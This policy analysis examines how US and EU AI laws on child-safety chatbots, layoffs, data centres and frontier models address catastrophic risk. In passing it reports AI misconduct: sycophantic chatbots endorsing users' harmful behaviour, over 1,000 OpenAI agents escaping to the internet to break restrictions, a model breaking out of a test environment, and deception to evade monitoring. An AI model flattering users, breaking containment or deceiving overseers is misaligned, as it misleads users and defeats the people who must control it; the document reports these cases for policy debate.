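Age checks do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. Any adult attacker would pass them. A system that identified every user might help investigators trace someone who had asked a model for help with a weapon, but age checks are designed to reveal as little as possible, which is sensible for privacy. For the same reason, an age check would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order required it to know its users' nationalities.

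### Whether the duties could cover more than children

The other duties look more promising, since risk assessments, audits, incident reports and liability are also what advocates want for frontier models. Companies such as OpenAI and Google also make both frontier models and chatbots that children use. But the duties in Adam's Law would need substantial changes to address catastrophic risk:

| Duty | In Adam's Law | What catastrophic risk would require |
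|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Harms caused by a child's own use of the chatbot | Harms to anyone from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Audit | Whether the operator follows the child safety rules | Whether the model is dangerous and its developer can control it |
| Incident reporting | Outsiders report to the company, and consumers can complain to the attorney general | The developer reports to officials who can act |
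| Liability | Compensation for a harmed child, and penalties per child | Penalties for carelessness before anyone is hurt, because no company could pay for a catastrophe |

The definition of "covered harm" narrowed the law the most. The June draft referred to harms "proximately caused by the use of a companion chatbot", whoever the user was, while the enacted version covers only harms caused by "the child's use". The law does not apply when an adult gets help from the same chatbot with a biological weapon. It also does not cover a chatbot that a company offers only to its own staff, although a loss of control could well begin inside a company. The incident reporting clause requires operators to accept reports from outsiders, but does not require them to report serious incidents to the state.

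The clause on flattery comes closest to the problem of alignment. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, companies use people's feedback to train chatbots to be helpful, but this can teach a model to validate users rather than give them accurate information. The analysis cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. A model that has learned to please people when its developers wanted it to help them is misaligned in a small way. If the clause led developers to fix the training, the benefit could extend well beyond children. But an operator can probably comply by filtering replies on children's accounts, which would leave the model unchanged.

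The law's audits could also affect policy on catastrophic risk. By 2029, some firms will have examined the largest AI companies, and the law would let an operator reuse an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially similar. SB 53, California's frontier law, requires no independent audit. On paper, the state now requires more outside checking of how a chatbot treats a teenager than of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. A legislator could use that contrast to argue for frontier audits, but advocates who expect dangerous systems within three years have little reason to value an audit due in January 2029.

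Lawsuits over children's deaths might set precedents that apply to other harms. In the Setzer case, a federal judge rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and let the family sue over the chatbot as a defective product. That reasoning doesn't depend on the user's age. But this was one trial judge's ruling in a case that later settled, and other courts may disagree. If judges strike down New York's loosely worded categories on free speech grounds, companies may cite the ruling against frontier laws too. Rules on testing and reporting would be easier to defend than rules on what a chatbot may say.

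### Whether chatbot laws replaced frontier laws

These laws did not begin with safety advocates choosing a frame for its appeal, which is what the claim of drift assumes. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the New York bill with the state's attorney general and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. In California, the supporters included groups of mothers, a school district and the Catholic bishops' conference. Encode, which had also sponsored SB 53, asked legislators to strengthen Adam's Law, but it was one of many groups involved. Very similar laws would probably have passed even if people worried about extinction had never mentioned children.

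Some legislators sponsored both chatbot and frontier AI bills. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the chatbot law and the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored the GUARD Act and the bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. California's bills had separate sponsors. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 but is not an author of Adam's Law.

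In both states, the governor signed the frontier law first, so the chatbot law can't simply have displaced it. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry*, 2025), ten months before the chatbot law. For the same reason, neither state supports the idea that a popular law opens the way to a stricter one. States with a chatbot law but no frontier law, such as Washington and Hawaii, could provide evidence on both questions when their legislatures return in 2027.

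One hint of displacement comes from New York. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes the 2026 session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how people use AI. But legislators seem unlikely to have strengthened the RAISE Act even without the chatbot bill, since the act had not yet taken effect and legislators rarely revise a law before seeing how it works.

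It is hard to see what the child safety bills in Congress could have displaced, because most of them are stuck too. In August 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal also sponsors (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). But the House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The bills do take up committee time and the attention of two senators who also care about frontier models, but shelving the GUARD Act would not have removed the obstacles to the Energy Department bill, such as Trump's opposition.

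### The exemption for child safety

A deal over federal preemption could still spare popular state laws at the expense of frontier laws. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump's December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and asked advisers to draft a federal statute overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The draft was to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but the order didn't list frontier models among them. If Congress passed a statute along those lines, Adam's Law would probably survive and SB 53 would probably not.

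An earlier attempt at preemption failed partly because of concern for children. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version with exemptions, then rejected it because she thought it could still let technology companies exploit children, among others. Governors and musicians also objected, but this is the clearest case in which concern for children helped protect frontier oversight.

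Exempting child safety makes that alliance harder to repeat. Suppose, hypothetically, that 45 senators want preemption, 20 oppose it only because of children, and 35 oppose it for other reasons. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a preemption bill would fail with 45 votes, but adding the exemption would bring it to 65 and override the frontier laws. If only ten senators object solely because of children, the exemption brings the total to 55, and the bill still fails. The risk to frontier laws therefore depends on how many of their allies would stop opposing preemption once child safety was exempt, and nobody has counted them.

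The administration has made child protection part of its offer. PYMNTS reports that a White House framework released in March 2026 endorsed parental controls and protections against sexual and self-harm content for minors. A June proposal reportedly went further by pairing age verification with preemption. If so, senators who want age checks would have a reason to accept the loss of state frontier AI laws. The effect on those laws would depend on the wording, since a clause overriding only state chatbot rules would leave them in place, while one overriding all state rules on AI development would end them.

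Preemption could also come with stronger oversight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block a release goes well beyond the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so advocates of frontier oversight might reasonably accept that trade. They would have much less reason to give up the state laws in exchange for age checks.

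So far the exemption has had more effect on what legislators choose to write than on which laws survive. Its first test may come in New York, where the RAISE Act and the chatbot law both take effect in January 2027. Bores sponsored both laws and Hochul signed them, but only the chatbot law covers a subject the administration has promised to leave to the states. If federal lawyers sue over the RAISE Act and leave the chatbot law alone, that will be the first direct evidence that the popular subject, child protection, survives to the detriment of catastrophic risk.

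## Job loss, worker programs and limits on development

Child safety laws at least place duties on AI companies, while most proposals about jobs place them on employers or taxpayers. Yet job loss was the theme Americans found most compelling in Trippenbach's message test. Some of the mildest AI bills in Congress are about jobs, but some of the legislators who talk about workers have also proposed one of the harshest, which would put very strict limits on AI development.

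### What is law and what is still a bill

The laws that deal directly with AI and layoffs are state notice rules that extend WARN acts, older laws requiring larger employers to give warning of mass layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes three of these rules, in New York, Connecticut and California, which require or will soon require employers to disclose whether AI contributed to a layoff. California will also publish quarterly figures on jobs lost to technology.

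Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed a national version, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would compile a public report.

Other federal bills would raise or spend money. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a trust fund for workers, funded by the companies that benefit most from AI. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports a bill by Senator Ron Wyden to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

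| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to act | Effect on how companies develop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York notice rule | In force since 2025 | Employers | None |
| Connecticut notice rule | In force since October 2026 | Employers | None |
| California SB 951 | Law, takes effect in July 2027 | Employers and a state agency | None |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill | Employers and federal agencies | None directly |
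| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Bill | Companies that gain most from AI | Slight, through cost |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Bill | Government | None |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Bill | Largest AI companies | Depends on whether the public gets a say in running them |

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

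New York's experience suggests that even the notice rules do little so far. In the year after the change, no employer there filed a notice citing AI. Yet Giella cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which American employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21 percent of all cuts and 2.6 times the figure a year earlier. Few of those cuts may have been in New York, or companies may be less willing to cite AI on a state form than to investors. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

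### Whether these measures touch dangerous systems

A company that uses AI issues a layoff notice after it has decided to cut staff, so the notice doesn't show what the developer's next model can do. The jobs that matter most for catastrophic risk are those of AI researchers, because a system that could do their work might speed up the creation of its successors. A layoff count would probably miss that, since a growing AI company can hand research to its models without dismissing anyone. Experts cited in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) expect the bigger change to be in the tasks people do at work, not in mass unemployment, and a layoff count would miss that too.

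Reporting could still lead to further legislation. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House version of the Hawley–Warner bill, said the data would help Congress "legislate accordingly". But the officials collecting it would be employment experts, and would probably recommend laws about employment. A reporting requirement aimed at catastrophic risk would make AI developers disclose how much of their research their own models do.

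Training and unemployment benefits soften the effects of AI deployment but don't directly influence development. They could help development along if people who feel protected object less to rapid change. Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when it set up the AI Safety Institute, endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's bill partly on these grounds. In Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, she says the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition".

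The two taxes fall more directly on the developers, but neither is a tax on automation in the usual sense of a charge per robot or job replaced. A one-time tax on stock takes a share of what a company is already worth, so it does not make the next training run more expensive, as a tax on the computing power used for training would. If Sanders's fund received shares instead of cash, the government might be able to vote them and press for caution, but it would also profit whenever the companies grew faster. Kelly's trust fund could also give the government an interest in the companies' growth, because a pause that cut their income might cut the money for retraining.

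### Whether worker programs took the place of limits

The clearest evidence that worker programs displace safety measures would be a bargain that traded one for the other. A company might offer to pay for retraining if Congress dropped a testing requirement, or a sponsor might withdraw a limit on development in return for a training program. Roll Call's September survey of AI bills in Congress lists no such bargain among the obstacles to the safety bills, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because bargains often happen in private.

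Worker bills could also crowd out limits on AI development even if no one agrees to trade one for the other. That seems unlikely in committee, because the Senate Finance Committee handles unemployment insurance, while Hawley's bill on testing advanced AI went to the Commerce Committee. The two would compete only for floor time, and no bill on either subject has reached the floor.

Some legislators have pursued both aims. Hawley sponsors both the layoff bill and the testing bill. The opening section of the testing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists "healthy labor and other markets" among the things that advanced AI puts at risk, alongside national security and public safety. Concern about jobs is therefore one of the bill's reasons for frontier oversight. Connecticut passed its layoff rule in the same year as its protection for whistleblowers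 at frontier companies.

Sanders's bills addressed catastrophic risk more directly over the course of 2026. He proposed a halt to new data centres in March, the wealth fund in June and a ban on superintelligence in September. If a popular subject such as jobs had drawn him away from catastrophic risk, the later bills should have had less to do with it. But the popular subject may not have caused the change either. Sanders's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* doesn't mention jobs. It justifies the September bill by citing recent incidents, including one in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and it warns of AI-designed bioweapons.

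The press release does borrow a villain from popular politics, the "AI oligarchs". Three days after the announcement, Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) reported that the bill's House sponsor, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, was calling for resistance to the same oligarchs and to job losses. So the public may hear about jobs and wealth while the bill deals with loss of control. Defenders of broadening frames hope for this arrangement, but most sponsors of worker bills, unlike Sanders and Casar, have not proposed anything like it.

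Workers may want limits more than compensation. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched videos of language models doing the main task of the viewer's occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Fear of job loss therefore doesn't seem to call for benefits, and legislators who respond with them may be choosing the remedy that is easiest to pass.

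### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. It has three main parts, according to their summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

- a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
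- a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions;
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.

Once the rules were in place, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Individuals who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". This is by far the strongest measure against catastrophic risk in the debate about jobs, because it would address both misuse and loss of control before a model reached the public.

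The bill's definitions are its weak point. Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, which is a lower bar than researchers usually set. A prosecutor could argue that the best current models already qualify.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical essay in a libertarian magazine, makes a similar point about the precursor traits. The bill defines these as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. The sponsors said in their press material that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. Criminal penalties also apply to reckless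 violations. Read literally, the ban on possession could reach a person who had only downloaded an open-weight model.

The essay also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weaker, since it would apply equally to licensing nuclear plants, and nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe on the scale the sponsors fear. The bill's vagueness is a more practical problem, because if the ban took effect as written, officials would have to either shut down much of the existing industry or decide for themselves which companies to spare.

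Even some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to warn about advanced AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argued that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It probably took no time away from milder oversight bills, which were already stalled.

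Casar also acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime, but the pause would take effect without one.

### Casar's narrower ban

By November Casar was arguing for a smaller bill that would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Casar called this "skinny bill" a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, Casar had posted "Ban RSI" a day after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a broader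 bill in September that included a temporary ban on recursive AI. Khanna also stated the concern plainly (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026).

A ban of this kind would limit automation in one occupation, AI research. Few people would notice the jobs it saved, but this is the clearest case where protecting jobs and reducing catastrophic risk would call for the same rule.

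The September bill is a poor starting point for the text because it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Its closest provision forbids systems able "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which arguably covers the models developers already use to write code. A ban only on research with no human involvement would be too narrow, because a company could comply by having one person approve whatever the model proposes. A middle course might require people to understand and approve each training run that a model has designed, but its effectiveness would depend on how seriously the company took the approval.

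Enforcing the rule would be harder than enforcing a ban on a product. Self-improvement would happen on a developer's own computers, possibly months before release, so a check at release would come too late. Inspectors would need access to the developer's internal work, or employees would have to report violations.

Casar will soon have more influence over what reaches a vote. Birenbaum (2026) reports in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* that Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries. Trump could still veto a ban. If the new House majority passes a retraining bill in 2027 and leaves the skinny bill in committee, that will be better evidence of displacement than anything from 2026.

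### Data centre moratoria

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres on 25 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026). Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* says the bill would halt building and upgrading until Congress passed AI legislation. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the sponsors wanted to gain time for strong federal rules. The bill had not become law by December.

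Most opposition to data centres has other causes. People who live near them object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of land. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, an analysis by the consultancy Penta, cites a Heatmap poll in which 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans backed a national moratorium, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 12 points on requiring safety reviews before new models are released and 14 points on worry about losing one's own job. These figures come from different polls, so the small differences mean little, but they give advocates no reason to think that jobs unite the parties better than safety does.

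A company can address most local complaints about a data centre without training a smaller model. It can pay for its own power supply, recycle its cooling water and build sound barriers, then open the data centre at full size. These measures would help neighbours but would not reduce catastrophic risk.

A strict national moratorium on building or upgrading data centres would affect risk by limiting the supply of computing power. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American data centres supply 100 units, of which developers use 20 for research and training and 80 for serving customers. Without a moratorium, both uses double within two years, so 40 units go to research and training. With one, the total stays at 100, but developers can still reach 40 by cutting the computing used for customers from 80 units to 60. The moratorium would make computing more expensive for everyone long before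 it stopped anyone from training a frontier model. Lost revenue from customers might eventually slow developers, and so might the ban on upgrades, which would keep them from putting better chips in existing buildings.

Construction could also move. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 to save electricity and land and lifted the pause in 2022. Developers built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia, though cheap land and power there, and the AI boom that followed, would have attracted some of them anyway. A county or state moratorium in the United States would be even easier to avoid, because a neighbouring county or state may welcome the tax revenue and construction jobs.

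On its own, the moratorium in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill could push frontier training into countries where American inspectors have no authority. Converge Digest reports that the bill would also restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar protections. Few if any countries have such rules, so this would amount to a near-worldwide halt on exports of American AI hardware. If the restriction held, companies would have few places to move their training. But it would face the same smuggling as the chip controls on China, on a much larger scale, and it would give other countries a strong reason to build their own chips.

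The moratorium might do more good as leverage than as a limit. Companies that want to build would have a reason to accept frontier oversight if the moratorium could not end without it. But the conditions for ending it also cover workers' livelihoods, electricity costs and the environment, and a future Congress could change them. If voters care mainly about electricity bills, Congress could lift the moratorium by passing a law on those alone.

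## Laws and commitments that name catastrophic risk

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that put duties on frontier developers because of what frontier models might do, not because of concerns about chips, children or jobs. Congress has only bills, and the White House has a one-page agreement that six companies signed voluntarily. All of these measures kept the original concern about catastrophic risk in their text, so they show what advocates can get with little or no broadening of the issue.

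| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main frame | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Never law; Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Catastrophic risk | 30% of the cost of training computation |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk, with a stress on transparency | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | $3 million for a repeat violation |
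| SB 315, Illinois | Law, takes effect in stages from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Product safety | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Catastrophic risk and American leadership | $10 million a day |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Bill | National security, public safety and jobs | At least $1 million a day, with no upper limit |
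| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Under negotiation | Catastrophic risk, especially weapons | Not settled |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Public trust | None |

In the United States, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or use a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. This threshold is far below human extinction, and one large cyberattack could meet it.

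### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

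OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. After legislators adopted several of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, used popular issues to argue against the bill, complaining that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

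The legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding month, including legislation on deepfakes. Those bills don't seem to have displaced SB 1047, since the legislature found time for all of them and signing one bill doesn't stop a governor from signing another. At most, the popular laws made the veto easier to defend.

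Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025 and favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
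|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty |
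| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's position | Lukewarm support | Endorsement |

The two bills are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in American AI policy because they had the same author, went to the same governor and covered much the same subject. They might seem to show that Wiener succeeded by talking about transparency instead of catastrophe.

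The texts of the bills don't support this very well. SB 53 uses the phrase "catastrophic risk" throughout, which is if anything blunter than SB 1047's "critical harm". SB 1047's official title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, already included "Innovation", a word meant to reassure industry. Wiener's emphasis did move towards transparency, but so did the duties, so no one can say whether Newsom responded to the new framing or to the new duties.

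Much else had changed too. Newsom's own experts had recommended something like SB 53. Large developers had promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, so the bill required them to do roughly what they had already promised. Biden's order on AI was in force at the time of the veto. By September 2025, Trump had revoked it and the Senate had refused to stop states from legislating, so a governor at odds with Trump had more reason to sign. These changes came together because Wiener designed SB 53 as an answer to the veto.

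Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, but he later signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue floor. Its main duties therefore fall on an even narrower set of companies than SB 1047 would have covered. If SB 1047's focus on the biggest models had been his real reason for the veto, he should have disliked SB 53 more. SB 1047's stricter duties, the companies' dislike of them and the change in national politics are likelier reasons why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

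SB 53 still gives California a mechanism against catastrophic risk. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, so the reporting covers systems the public never sees. The incident rules are weaker. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an escape that hurts nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model having deceived its developer to get around monitoring.

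### New York and Illinois

New York shows more clearly how a law's duties can change while its framing stays the same. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it on the model of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

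The bill lost its strongest duty through ordinary compromise, after months of industry lobbying and about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Bores did not switch to talking about children or China between June and December, so a change in framing does not explain the loss.

Illinois then went further than either state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the first law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties don't start until January 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

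The Daily Herald reports that legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the start date and ruled out private lawsuits, but they kept the audit requirement.

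Requirements grew stricter in one respect from one state law to the next, within a year and without a broader framing of the issue. California started with disclosure and Illinois added outside checks, as the theory of layering would predict. California and New York both gave up a ban on releasing dangerous models, and no state has restored one yet. An Illinois auditor will be able to report that a developer broke its own rules, but not to keep a model off the market.

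### Europe's product safety law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law that sorted AI systems by use, and it did not have frontier models in mind. The proposal would have banned a few uses and set requirements for high-risk ones, such as software in medical devices or hiring, to meet before sale. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use.

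Legislators had started to discuss such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its popularity drew attention to the gap. A year later France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, after the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied against regulation. The final agreement kept binding duties and added a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in that tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

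Developers in the stricter tier must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks developers must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the legal duties still apply to them. CGTN (2026) contrasted these obligations with the voluntary commitments that even Biden's order had largely relied on.

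The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while a single violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model. Its powers to do this and to impose fines took effect only in August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

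The AI Act is the best case for the view that a broad frame can carry concern about catastrophic risk. It is hard to imagine the Commission proposing a separate law on loss of control in 2021, and a later proposal would probably have taken years. The AI Act already had staff, deadlines and governments committed to it, so people worried about frontier models could add provisions to it. But they hadn't chosen the product safety frame for its appeal, because the Commission had chosen it before many of them took an interest.

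Because of this origin, the duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. A model that a developer keeps for its own research probably falls outside them, though loss of control could begin with such a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the original rules on high-risk uses but left the duties on frontier models, which were added later, on schedule.

Europe also dealt more carefully with the problem of writing a fixed computation threshold into a statute. Suppose, for illustration, that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same abilities. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028, which is well under the American threshold, and would be just as capable of helping someone make a weapon. The European Commission can put a model in the stricter tier even if its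 training used less than 10^25 operations. California's technology department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, and the leading federal bill would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them.

### The bills in Congress

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It began in June 2026 as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft as mainly about model safety and effects on workers. The worker provisions did not displace the frontier part, which the sponsors introduced as a separate bill in July.

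The FRONTIER Act's sponsors appealed to both catastrophic risk and international competition. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte promised to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and to keep the United States the global leader in AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, then said guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Speaker Johnson later used the same rivalry to argue against a moratorium.

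The duties depend on a developer's size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on its risks when deploying it and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control as an incident, whether or not it injures someone. The higher tiers go by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

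- Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must in addition retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports to the government at least every six months.

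The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and the verification organization checks whether that framework is good enough. No state law requires the second check. If the verification organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The test of "good enough" is lenient. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $400 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so the model passes. Most people would not accept a 1 percent chance of losing more than half of a year's American output. A fixed limit on risk, like the one Chauncey Starr suggested for nuclear power, could stop that model however large its benefits.

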